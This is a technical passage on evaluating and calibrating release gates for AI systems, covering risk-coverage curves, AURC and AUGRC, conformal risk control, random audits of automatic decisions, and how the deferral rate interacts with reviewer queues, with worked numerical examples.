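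The 12.5% is probably too optimistic, because the retailer chose this point based on how well it did on these same ten candidates. Before relying on it, the team should check the threshold on new cases or choose it by a method with a finite-sample guarantee.

### The area under the curve and its fault

Researchers who compare many scoring methods often want one number for the whole curve. The most common is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), the average of the selective risks at every step:

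AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here R_k is the selective risk when the gate decides only its k most confident cases. The retailer's ten values average 0.141, and lower is better.

The error at rank 4 contributes 0.110 of that total because it counts as one error in four decisions, then one in five, and so on down the list. It would have contributed 0.293 at rank 1, whereas the error at rank 10 contributes 0.010. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight of an error in a large population as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. The weight is about 0.7 in the middle of the ranking, 2.3 at the edge of the most confident tenth and 4.6 at the edge of the most confident hundredth, so a few high-confidence errors can dominate the result.

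Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the gate's errors by all candidates, including the deferred ones. This is the last column of the table. The area under the new curve is the AUGRC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

In this formula, acc is the gate's accuracy when it decides everything. AUROC is the same measure as for the automated judges, applied to the gate's confidence in right and wrong verdicts. The retailer's gate has an accuracy of 0.7. Its seven right and three wrong verdicts make 21 pairs, and in four of them the wrong verdict has the higher confidence, so the AUROC is 17/21. The AUGRC is then 4/21 × 0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3², or 0.040 + 0.045 = 0.085. (Averaging the table's last column gives 0.10, because the formula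 joins the points with sloping lines instead of steps.)

The AUGRC is the share of all candidates that the gate would decide wrongly, averaged over every coverage level. It is also the probability that, of two candidates drawn at random, the first is an error and has the higher confidence. Traub and colleagues describe a slightly different event, in which either both candidates are errors or only one is and it has the higher confidence. That event has a probability of 0.17 here, twice the AUGRC.

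Which gate is better can depend on which of the two areas is used. Suppose gate A makes its errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10, and gate B makes its errors at ranks 5, 6 and 7.

| Measure | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.197 |
| AUGRC | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Both gates are right 70% of the time, and gate A puts fewer pairs in the wrong order (7 of 21, against 9), but its AURC is much worse. This happens with real data too. On a benchmark of six image datasets and 13 confidence scores, Traub and colleagues found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five datasets. In one comparison, a handful of confident errors gave the method with better accuracy and ranking a worse AURC. Many of the images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so a release team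 that finds a very confident error should first check that its record of the candidate's true status is correct.

Weighting confident errors heavily has some justification for a release gate, because no reviewer sees a confident false release. But AURC weights errors only by their confidence rank, so a harmless false block would count as much as a false release at the same rank.

Neither area is a good basis for choosing a gate that will run at one operating point. Franc and colleagues show that AURC is the expected selective risk when coverage is picked uniformly at random, but release teams don't choose coverage that way. Gate A is the better choice at 80% coverage, and gate B at 40%. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) gives a real example with two confidence measures from the same model. In one test, one measure did better over the whole curve and the other did better by 8.2 percentage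 points at the planned operating point, though either difference could have been due to chance. According to the paper, AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC when two scores share one classifier, because accuracy is then the same for both.

### Scoring the gate and its reviewers together

The curve does not reflect what reviewers do with the deferred candidates. In the earlier table of 100 candidates, reviewers receive six unacceptable ones, and selective risk is 7.5% whether they stop four of these or none. Assuming they approve every acceptable candidate they receive, the gate and reviewers together decide correctly on 92% of the candidates if reviewers stop four and 88% if they stop none.

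Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure the combination:

reliability = coverage × accuracy of automatic decisions + (1 − coverage) × success rate of reviewers

They applied this to 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent also states its confidence, and answers below a confidence threshold go to a clinician. Although the agents decide single cases rather than releases, a release team can do the same calculations on its own past candidates.

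The researchers set a reliability target of 76%. For each system, they used half the cases to find the threshold with the least review, aiming five points above the target as a safety margin. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability was at least 76%. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

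| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower bound on reliability | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Among the answers accepted without review, Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 78%.

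The size of the gap depends on the target. At an 80% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 59.2% of answers to review and Sonnet 5 had to send 41.6%. At 71%, both sent about 12%, although GPT-5.4 narrowly failed the test. Some systems state only a few distinct confidence values, so their review rates move in large steps. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a better confidence signal, but it had to send 61.9% of answers to review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. A stricter definition of success, which also required answers to be free of serious procedural faults, raised the review rates to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5.

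All of these figures assume that reviewers get 90% of cases right, but no clinician reviewed the deferred cases for the study. If reviewers get 80% right, 68.8% of GPT-5.4's cases and 41.6% of Sonnet 5's need review. The calculation also applies one success rate to every deferred case, although Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that deferral may send reviewers the hardest ones. The last row of the table is therefore the most useful to a team with no data on its reviewers, since it turns the assumption into a requirement the team can check.

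Better reviewers can't make up for a gate that defers too few cases. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target. The lower bound on that estimate was 72.5%, and even perfect reviewers would have raised the bound by only about one point.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Everything so far assumes that the team knows the truth about each past candidate. It usually doesn't for blocked candidates, because they never reach users. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem from his work for a lending company. When a loan officer refused an application, nobody could learn whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

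If nobody investigates the blocked candidates, the team can only give a range for selective risk. In the table of 100 candidates, the gate made two false releases and blocked 16 candidates. Anywhere from none to all 16 of those blocks could be false, so selective risk lies between 2.5% and 22.5%.

The range can be much narrower when the team compares a proposed gate with the current one. Suppose the new gate would release five of the 16 blocked candidates and give the same verdict as the old one on everything else. The other 11 don't affect the comparison, because both gates block them and so make the same errors on them. The two gates' error counts therefore differ by at most five in either direction, and the team could find the exact difference by investigating those five candidates. A proposed gate that is only stricter is easier to evaluate, because the old gate released the additional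 candidates it would block, and the team can observe their outcomes.

Even those outcomes arrive late. If half of all false releases are discovered within 30 days, and the team has found two among the candidates it released 30 days ago, the true number is probably nearer four. A new gate will also look better than an old one because there has been less time to find faults in its releases. To compare them fairly, the team should count only the faults found within the same period after each release, such as 90 days, and leave out candidates released more recently than that.

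### Auditing automatic decisions at random

Unlike a lender that has refused a loan, a team that has blocked a candidate can still examine it without releasing it. The team can therefore pick some automatic decisions at random, both releases and blocks, and have people investigate them in depth. These auditors shouldn't know what the gate decided, or they may just agree with it. They will still miss faults that no test or reading of the transcripts would expose.

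Auditing every decision at the same rate is simple but finds few errors. Teams usually prefer to audit doubtful decisions more often, but then they must weight the results. Suppose the gate made 400 automatic decisions, of which 100 were close to a threshold and 300 were confident.

| Group | Decisions | Audited at random | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a threshold | 100 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
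| Confident | 300 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 400 | 80 | 11 | | 30 |

Each audited decision is weighted by one divided by its chance of being audited. An audited decision in the confident group stands for ten, so an error there counts as ten errors. The estimated error rate is 30 in 400, or 7.5%. Without weights, it would be higher, at 11 in 80, or 13.8%, because the audits concentrated on the doubtful cases. The same weights apply to a risk–coverage curve, where each audited decision counts as two or ten in both the coverage and the error count.

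Unweighted averages can be too high or too low. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) constructs two cases with a true average of 0.5, in which an auditor checks every high-scoring item and few others. As the auditor checks fewer of the others, the unweighted average approaches 0.75 in one case and 0.25 in the other.

Weighting makes the estimate sensitive to each error found in the confident group. A second error there would raise the estimated overall error rate from 7.5% to 10%, while finding none would lower it to 5%. Even after 30 clean audits, the error rate in that group could plausibly be as high as about 10%, which would mean 30 undetected errors.

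This affects where the next audits should go. Jerzy Neyman's standard rule allocates audits in proportion to each group's size times the spread of its results. If the first round found no errors in the confident group, its measured spread would be zero and it would get no more audits. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) avoids this by basing the spread on the upper bound of 3/n for the error rate, where n is the number of audits. With an upper bound of 3/30, or 10%, the confident group has a spread of 0.3, and its size times spread is 90. The doubtful group, at a 20% error rate, has a spread of 0.4 and a product of 40. About 69% of the next audits should therefore go to the confident decisions.

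A team can also use the results to adjust the gate as it runs. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an expert reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and a random sample of those above it. An error found in the random sample raises the threshold, and an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If a team wants no more than 10% of errors to escape review and checks 5% of the decisions above the threshold, an error in the random sample raises the threshold 170 times as much as an error below the threshold lowers it.

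This keeps the share of missed errors near the target even if the system changes over time, but only after many errors. With these settings and a step size of 0.05, the theorem guarantees a share within five percentage points of the target only after 800 errors. A release gate won't have that many, though a model that marks thousands of test conversations might. For the gate, random audits mainly help measure errors, and perhaps deter submitters from exploiting it.

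### Error bands

A risk–coverage curve drawn from ten candidates looks as exact as one drawn from ten thousand, but its error rates are much less certain. At 30% coverage, the retailer's gate had made no errors in three decisions, yet the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 63%. At 80% coverage, with one error in eight decisions, the bound is 47%. The same error rate over 80 decisions, or ten errors, would give a bound of about 20%. The team should plot these bounds with the curve. Otherwise, it may choose between gates because of results on only one or two candidates.

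The left end of the curve is always the least certain because it is estimated from the fewest decisions. Chatrath and colleagues shade the part of their graph with fewer than 19 accepted cases and call the estimates there unstable. Even 19 correct verdicts in a row are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 15%.

These bounds apply to one point chosen in advance. If the team instead picks the best point on the whole curve, that point may look good partly by chance. *SIFT* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the thresholds considered. With ten thresholds, the upper bound at 80% coverage rises from 47% to 63%. The clinical audits show how much this selection can matter. Across all the reliability targets tried, only 46% of thresholds passed on new cases when the researchers aimed exactly at the target, compared with 95% when they aimed five points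 higher.

The uncertainty bands around the curve will be too narrow if the team counts related candidates as independent. Three checkpoints from one fine-tuning job probably share the same faults, so the team should treat them as one group. A frontier developer with ten past releases can't learn much from a curve of release verdicts, but it may have enough data to draw a curve for the model that grades its test conversations. It could then use that curve to decide which grades a person should check.

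## Calibrating the threshold so that the error rate is guaranteed

A threshold that would have made few errors on past candidates may make more on new ones, especially if the team chose it because it did well on those past candidates. Conformal risk control accounts for this by adding a safety margin, which is larger when there are fewer past candidates. With this margin, one kind of error has a guaranteed limit, as long as new candidates resemble past ones.

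### How conformal risk control works

The method needs a calibration set of past candidates whose outcomes are known and that the team did not use to build the gate. Suppose the retailer has 99 such candidates and wants false releases to make up at most 5% of all the candidates it receives. For any release threshold, it can check which of the 99 the gate would have released and which of those were unacceptable. The loss for a candidate is 1 if the gate would have falsely released it at that threshold and 0 otherwise.

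The retailer then picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of false releases among the n past candidates and α is the limit. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k can be at most 4. Adding 1 to k treats the next candidate as a false release before anyone has seen it.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the next candidate then has at most a 5% chance of being a false release. The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, that the loss has a known maximum, and that tightening the threshold never increases the loss on any case. Any trained model that affects the loss must also stay fixed, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states explicitly.

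The guarantee follows from comparing the retailer's threshold with the one the team could set if it knew the outcomes of all 100 candidates, the 99 past ones and the next one. That hypothetical threshold would be the most permissive one with at most five false releases among the 100. It doesn't depend on the candidates' order. Under exchangeability, each candidate is equally likely to arrive last, so the last one has at most a 5% chance of being a false release at that threshold. The retailer's real threshold allows at most four false releases among the 99, so it allows at most five among the 100 whatever the last candidate's outcome. It is therefore at least as strict as the hypothetical threshold. Tightening a threshold can't create a false release, so the 5% limit also applies to the real one.

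*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new candidates. The rate for a particular threshold can be higher. If the gate's scores are continuous and it makes enough errors for the limit to matter, a threshold set from 99 cases has an actual false-release rate above 5% about 44% of the time, and above 9% about one time in 20.

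### Abstention in language models

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, were early to apply this method to language models. Their model answers a question several times and judges how many of its answers agree. It gives the answer with the most matches, or says "I don't know" if the number of matches is below the calibrated threshold. On a dataset with long answers, their method abstained less often than methods based on the probability the model gave to its own words. With short answers, the two approaches did about equally well.

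Agreement can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. The guarantee still holds because such errors also appear in the calibration set, and the rule makes the model abstain more to compensate.

A team can also use a limit that holds with high confidence for the particular threshold it has chosen. One standard version adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails and n is the number of cases. For 95% confidence with 99 cases, the margin is 12 percentage points, so this version cannot guarantee a 5% limit. Conformal risk control adds about one point with the same number of cases.

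*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to models that solve a problem several times and choose the answer by a vote that gives more weight to better reasoning. The system abstains if the winning answer's share of the vote is too low. On a set of school maths problems, it abstained on fewer than 5% and got 90.1% of the rest right, compared with 82.3% for a simple majority vote. Most of this gain came from the weighted vote, which reached 87.4% without any abstention. Gu and colleagues also prove that abstaining raises accuracy only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to clear the threshold, so calibration can't make a release gate more accurate if its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

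### Joint error and the error rate among releases

These guarantees limit joint error, the share of all cases in which the system acts and is wrong. Suppose a gate releases 10% of submissions automatically, and wrong releases make up 4% of all submissions. The gate meets a 5% limit on joint error, but 40% of its automatic releases are wrong.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, criticise the 2024 method for this reason. They argue that the useful figure is the chance that a given answer is right, because anyone can see whether the system has answered. However, their own bound on this figure ignores sampling error, because it treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. If a model gets 75 of 100 calibration questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 67%.

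*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard theorem for conformal risk control does not apply when the loss is the error rate among releases, because this rate can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. This happened on the retailer's risk–coverage curve. The paper's own method guarantees the error rate only approximately, for large calibration sets.

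*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) keeps a guarantee for small samples by testing thresholds one at a time, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, the procedure calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the outputs the system would release. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure tries the next, more permissive threshold. Otherwise, it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first failure, the procedure needs no further correction for testing many thresholds.

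Kotte also gives a quick check on whether a limit is realistic. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and at most a share α of releases may be wrong, the system must withhold at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of its outputs, however good its confidence score is. If 20% of the retailer's candidates are unacceptable and the retailer wants at most 5% of releases to be bad, the gate must withhold at least 15.8% of candidates. In practice it will withhold more, since no real score picks out exactly the bad ones.

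### The Cho–Sun procedure

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) also limits the error rate among releases, and it lets the team compare many rules on the same data. In its setting, one model answers a question, a second model scores the answer and gives feedback, and the first model can then revise its answer, for up to ten rounds. A release rule consists of a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. The system releases the first answer that reaches the minimum score within that number of rounds, and sends the question to an expert if none does.

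Cho and Sun considered minimum scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 with one to ten rounds, which makes 30 rules. They set the tolerance at 5% errors among released answers and accepted a 10% chance of approving a rule that exceeds it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give each rule a share of the 10% chance of failure before collecting any data. The three ten-round rules get a ninth each, and the other 27 divide the rest equally.
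2. Run the system on pilot questions, drawing one of the three minimum scores at random for each. When an answer reaches that score, an expert marks it right or wrong. Continue until the experts have marked a fixed number of answers.
3. For each rule, count the marked answers it would have released and the errors among them. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 5%.
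4. Apply the weighted Holm correction. Sort the rules by p-value divided by share, and approve the first if its p-value is no larger than its share of the 10%. Redistribute that share among the remaining rules in proportion to theirs, test the next rule, and stop at the first failure.
5. Choose the approved rule that released the largest share of pilot questions. If no rule passed, send every question to an expert.

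The binomial test in step 3 is exact, so it works with small samples. A ten-round rule passes if its p-value is at most 1.1%, which takes 88 released answers without an error. The correction in step 4 keeps the chance of approving any bad rule below 10%, so the team can use the same data to pick whichever approved rule it prefers.

Cho and Sun tested the procedure on 8,495 questions about financial reports, setting aside 1,000 to measure the results. They repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of expert labels.

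| Expert labels | Average share of questions automated | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 4,000 | 21.67% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

With 1,000 labels, the procedure approved a rule in only three of the 30 runs and sent every question to experts in the other 27. With 5,000 labels, it chose that same rule in 29 runs. The rule requires a perfect score within ten rounds and automates 25% of the questions. More labels therefore mostly raised the chance of approving one good rule. Its error rate of 1.20% comes from three errors in 250 released answers, so the true rate could be about 3%, which is still below the tolerance.

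The method needs many labels partly because the random draw spreads them over three minimum scores. Few answers get a perfect score, so roughly one label in eight helped to test the selected rule. The number of labels needed also grows with the inverse square of the margin between a rule's true error rate and the tolerance. In a simulation, a margin of five percentage points required 600 labels and a margin of one point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this inverse-square growth.

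The procedure did worse on a subset of 1,676 harder questions. With a 5% tolerance, it approved no rule in any run, even with 800 labels, although the best rule's error rate on the calibration questions was only 1.48%. With a 10% tolerance, it approved that rule in 22 of 30 runs.

Simpler rules based on repeated high scores did badly. Releasing an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 automated 77% to 87% of the questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring consecutive perfect scores automated at most 1.3% of the questions.

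The labels in this study came from the benchmark's answer key, an improved grading program and checks against the source reports, not from experts. Cho and Sun dropped 377 questions whose answers they could not settle. Experts would disagree more and cost more. If marking an answer takes as long as handling a question, it takes about 20,000 further questions to recover the time spent on 5,000 labels.

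### How many past cases a guarantee needs

The table gives the smallest samples that can support an error limit of 5% or 1%. The conformal columns count all past candidates, including those the gate would defer, and their limit applies to joint error. The binomial columns count only automatic releases. They give 95% confidence that the error rate among those releases is within the limit, for one threshold fixed in advance.

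| False releases seen | Conformal, 5% limit | Conformal, 1% limit | Binomial, 5% limit | Binomial, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 99 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 39 | 199 | 93 | 473 |

The conformal numbers are smaller because the guarantee is weaker. In the earlier table of 100 candidates, two of the gate's 64 releases were false. The gate meets a 5% limit on joint error, since (2 + 1)/(100 + 1) is about 3%. But a gate with a true error rate of 5% among its releases would do at least this well 37% of the time, so the binomial test does not support approving it.

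A developer with four major releases a year would need nearly five years to collect 19 cases and nearly 15 to collect 59. Meeting the 1% limit would take about 25 years with the conformal method and 75 with the binomial test. Even these figures assume that the gate would have released every model, that every model was acceptable, and that the first models are still comparable to the last. Therefore, no calibration method can justify approving major releases automatically.

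Such a developer can still calibrate the model that marks its test conversations, for example by limiting the error rate among the marks that the gate accepts without human review.

A team that ships often can reach 59 releases sooner. At the pace of Maiorano's gate, which handled more than 20 releases in four weeks, this would take about 12 weeks, though closely related versions provide less evidence than independent candidates.

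### Guarantees that a gate can meet by doing nothing

A gate that defers every candidate makes no false releases, so it meets any limit on them. The Cho–Sun guarantee also held in the 27 runs where the gate automated nothing.

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) studies this problem in systems that sort security alerts by attack type. In one run, a classifier met its error limit by never acting on an alert. The failure did not recur in 20 retrainings, so Li withdrew the claim that this classifier was incapable of the task. Whatever caused the failure in that run, the guarantee still allows a classifier to meet its error limit by never acting.

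Li addresses this by requiring a minimum action rate as well as a maximum joint error. If joint error is at most α and the system acts on at least a share ρ of cases, the error rate among its actions is at most α/ρ, and it handles at least ρ − α of all cases correctly. With a 5% limit on joint error and an 80% action rate, at most 6.25% of the automatic decisions are wrong, and at least 75% of all cases get a correct automatic decision. With an action rate of 10%, as in the example of the gate with 40% bad releases, the same limit only ensures that at most half of the automatic decisions are wrong.

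The action rate is easy to certify because it doesn't require labels. The team fixes the threshold, runs the gate on m new cases and subtracts √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) from the share it acts on. With 200 cases and 90% confidence, the margin is 7.6 percentage points. If the gate acts on 60% of them, the team can certify an action rate of at least 52.4%.

Li tested 18 combinations of language model and dataset with a 5% error limit and a 50% minimum action rate, and 16 passed. In the two that failed, no threshold could have reached the minimum action rate without exceeding the error limit. Passing would have required a better model or score, and more calibration data would not have helped.

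A system can also appear to make fewer errors if someone relaxes the definition of an error. Li proves that a classifier's mistakes can only end up as wrong automatic decisions, cases left to people, or answers that a coarser definition counts as correct. If the retailer stops treating a leaked postcode as personal data, its false-release rate falls but its customers are no safer. The team should therefore set the definition of an unacceptable candidate before calibrating and report any change to it.

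### Are conformal thresholds better than tuned ones?

Three comparisons from 2026 suggest that conformal thresholds usually don't produce fewer errors than ordinary ones for the same amount of review. In one of Li's tests, an ordinary threshold tuned on the calibration data did about as well as the conformal one. With a 1% limit, both handled 85.8% of alerts correctly. With a 5% limit, the tuned threshold let the system act on every alert and get 96.7% right, compared with 95.9% for the conformal threshold. An earlier version of the paper had reported a large advantage for the conformal method, but it disappeared after Li corrected an error in the comparison.

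Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three language models debate exam questions and looked at 586 cases in which all three agreed on a wrong answer. A conformal rule flagged 81.9% of these cases for human review, and three simple confidence thresholds flagged 79.4% to 80.0%. The conformal rule also flagged 31.9% of the cases in which the models agreed on the right answer, while the simple thresholds flagged 26.8% to 35.1%.

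*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) compares rules for checking passport photos against 14 criteria, such as open eyes and even lighting. For each criterion, the system accepts the photo, rejects it or asks for another. The table gives average results for single criteria.

| Rule | Compliant photos rejected | Violations accepted | New photo requested |
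|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, tuned | 2.7% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Two tuned thresholds | 1.5% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Conformal, both classes together | 3.5% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Conformal, each class separately | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Conformal, with a random element | 2.6% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

Chow's rule accepted as few violations as the conformal rule calibrated on each class separately, rejected fewer compliant photos and asked for slightly fewer new photos. The conformal rule with a random element did slightly better than Chow's rule on all three measures, but it has no separate guarantee for violations. The two tuned thresholds rejected the fewest compliant photos but accepted more violations. The similar results are not surprising because, with only two possible labels, the first two conformal rules are thresholds on the same score, so they can't rank cases better than a tuned rule. They differ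 from tuned rules only in how they choose the thresholds.

The guarantee mainly protects a team against being misled by a small or lucky calibration set. Kotte found that abstention rules without a guarantee broke their error limits in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. That is close to the 10% chance of failure that Kotte's guarantee allows, but a team with an untested rule doesn't know its chance of failure in advance. A team with thousands of labelled cases can get most of the same protection by tuning a threshold on half of them and testing it once on the other half. With fewer than a hundred cases, calculating the guarantee is more useful, often because it shows the data can't support the error limit the team wants.

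In some designs, the guarantee also covers only part of the system. Wang and colleagues calibrated a threshold for each round of debate, but their guarantee does not apply if the debate stops at the first round that produces a single plausible answer. A release gate that repeats its tests until a candidate passes has the same problem.

### Calibrating each class separately

A limit on false releases as a share of all candidates can be nearly meaningless when unacceptable candidates are rare. If only 4% of candidates are unacceptable, a gate that releases everything meets a 5% limit.

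The passport study found a similar problem with conformal prediction, which gives each photo a set of plausible labels. With one calibration for both classes, set coverage (the share of photos whose set contains the true label) was about 90% overall, as intended, but only 37% among photos that violated one particular criterion. Calibrating compliant photos and violations separately brought average set coverage for violations to between 89% and 92% on every criterion.

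A release gate can do the same by applying the conformal rule only to past unacceptable candidates, which limits the share of unacceptable candidates that the gate releases. A 10% limit requires at least nine past unacceptable candidates and a 5% limit at least 19, and with these minimum numbers the threshold must be strict enough that the gate would release none of them. The gate in the table of 100 candidates released two of the 20 unacceptable candidates, so to meet a 5% limit the team would have to tighten the threshold until the gate released none of the 20.

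Unacceptable candidates are often too scarce for this calibration, as with Maiorano's gate, which blocked two builds in 38 runs. A team can add deliberately faulty candidates, but the gate may catch these more easily than real ones, which would make the calibrated threshold too permissive.

A release gate can test several categories without a stricter error limit for each one. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova tried to guarantee that all 14 label sets would be right at once, which required a much stricter limit for each criterion, and the system then asked for a new photo in at least 96% of cases. But a photo must pass every criterion, so a bad one gets through only if the system misses the violation on the criterion concerned. The same holds for a release gate that requires a pass in every category. If each unacceptable candidate has a fault in one known category, a 5% limit on misses in each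 category also limits misses for the whole gate to 5%.

### When past cases stop being comparable

The guarantee fails if new candidates differ from the calibration set in ways that affect errors. A new model family is the clearest example. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate exceeded the limit. The system still exceeded the limit in 14 of them. A method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome did no better. That result needs checking, because the paper's update formula lowers the threshold after too many errors, which would release more candidates.

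Kotte also tested a monitor that allows automatic release only while the accumulated evidence supports it. The monitor approved none of the 16 transfers but still released 65% to 97% of outputs where the limit was achievable. It requires the outcome of every case, including withheld ones, and few release teams could collect all of that.

Changing the judge can break the guarantee even if the candidates stay the same. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of models that turn questions into database queries, finds that the reported risk depends on where the correctness labels come from. A team that calibrates against one judge's labels limits the rate of disagreement with that judge, which may differ from the rate of real errors. Changing the tests can also break the guarantee, because old and new scores are no longer comparable.

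*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to changing data by giving more weight to the most relevant past cases. This can help with gradual drift, but a team facing a new model family has no relevant cases to weight. Recalibrating is usually simpler, and the amount of work depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the team should do before the gate releases again |
|---|---|
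| New judge, or new instructions for the old one | Validate the judge, rescore the stored answers and reset the threshold using the existing human labels |
| New or harder tests | Run past candidates on the new tests and reset the threshold |
| New definition of "unacceptable" | Relabel past candidates and reset the threshold |
| New model family, or new tools and users | Defer every candidate until there are enough new cases with known outcomes |
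| Too many errors in random audits | Stop automatic releases, find the cause and recalibrate on recent cases |

The first three repairs require the team to keep each candidate, its test transcripts and the human labels, as well as the final scores. The team should also decide in advance how many audit errors will stop automatic releases. If the limit is a 5% error rate and the team audits 100 releases, a gate exactly at the limit would produce ten or more errors only about 3% of the time, so ten is a reasonable trigger for a single check.

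Frequent recalibration raises the chance of setting a bad threshold at some point. Each threshold set with 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of allowing an error rate above the limit. After ten independent recalibrations, the chance that at least one threshold was bad could be as high as 40%. A team that expects to recalibrate ten times can require 99.5% confidence each time, which raises the minimum sample for a 5% error limit from 59 error-free releases to 104.

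## Fitting the deferral rate to reviewer capacity

The thresholds determine how many candidates go to reviewers, who have limited time. If the gate defers more than they can handle, candidates queue, and the delay makes deferring less worthwhile. We assume here that reviewers never make mistakes, although in practice their accuracy tends to fall as their workload grows.

### How waiting grows with the deferral rate

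Suppose the retailer's gate receives 40 candidates a day and its reviewers can clear 10. The simplest queueing model gives the mean time from deferral to decision:

mean time in days = 1 / (reviews possible per day − candidates deferred per day)

At a deferral rate of 20%, the gate defers eight candidates a day, and the mean time is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. Raising the rate to 24% adds 1.6 candidates a day and makes the mean time five times as long, at 1/(10 − 9.6), or 2.5 days.

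| Deferral rate | Deferred per day | Mean time to a decision | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0.17 days | 0.7 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 22% | 8.8 | 0.83 days | 7.3 |
| 24% | 9.6 | 2.5 days | 24 |
| 25% | 10 | No stable value | No stable value |

The last column includes the candidate under review and follows from Little's law, by which the average number of candidates in a queue equals their arrival rate times the mean time each spends there. Some candidates take much longer than the mean. About one in seven takes more than a day at a 20% deferral rate, and more than five days at 24%.

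The formula treats the reviewers as a single team that works on one candidate at a time. It assumes that candidates arrive independently and at random, that review times vary widely, following an exponential distribution, that nobody withdraws a candidate, and that conditions stay the same long enough for the queue to settle. If every review took exactly a tenth of a day instead of varying, the mean time at a 24% deferral rate would fall to 1.3 days. If submissions bunch together before a product launch, waits will be longer than the formula predicts.

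Deferring 25% of candidates so that reviewers are never idle would create a backlog averaging about 36 candidates after 100 working days, and it would keep growing. The excess from busy days carries over, but reviewers can't save spare hours from quiet days. The team also won't know its exact deferral rate. In the earlier table, the gate deferred 20 of 100 candidates, which is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%. At 29%, nearly 12 candidates a day would go to a team that can clear 10.

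*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, points out that capping daily review work protects reviewers but lets the backlog grow without limit. The institution must also control what enters the queue, for example by raising the price of submission when the load is high.

### Adding the queue to the thresholds

A deferred candidate waits, and it also delays the candidates behind it. Suppose a review takes 1.5 of reviewers' time, on the scale where a false release costs 100 and a false block 10, and each day that a candidate waits costs 1. With eight candidates arriving and ten leaving per day, the queue shrinks by two a day on average until it is empty. A candidate that joins b others therefore makes the queue one longer for about (b + 1)/2 days, which is the total delay it causes to itself and others. This gives:

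cost of review = 1.5 + (b + 1)/2 = 2 + b/2

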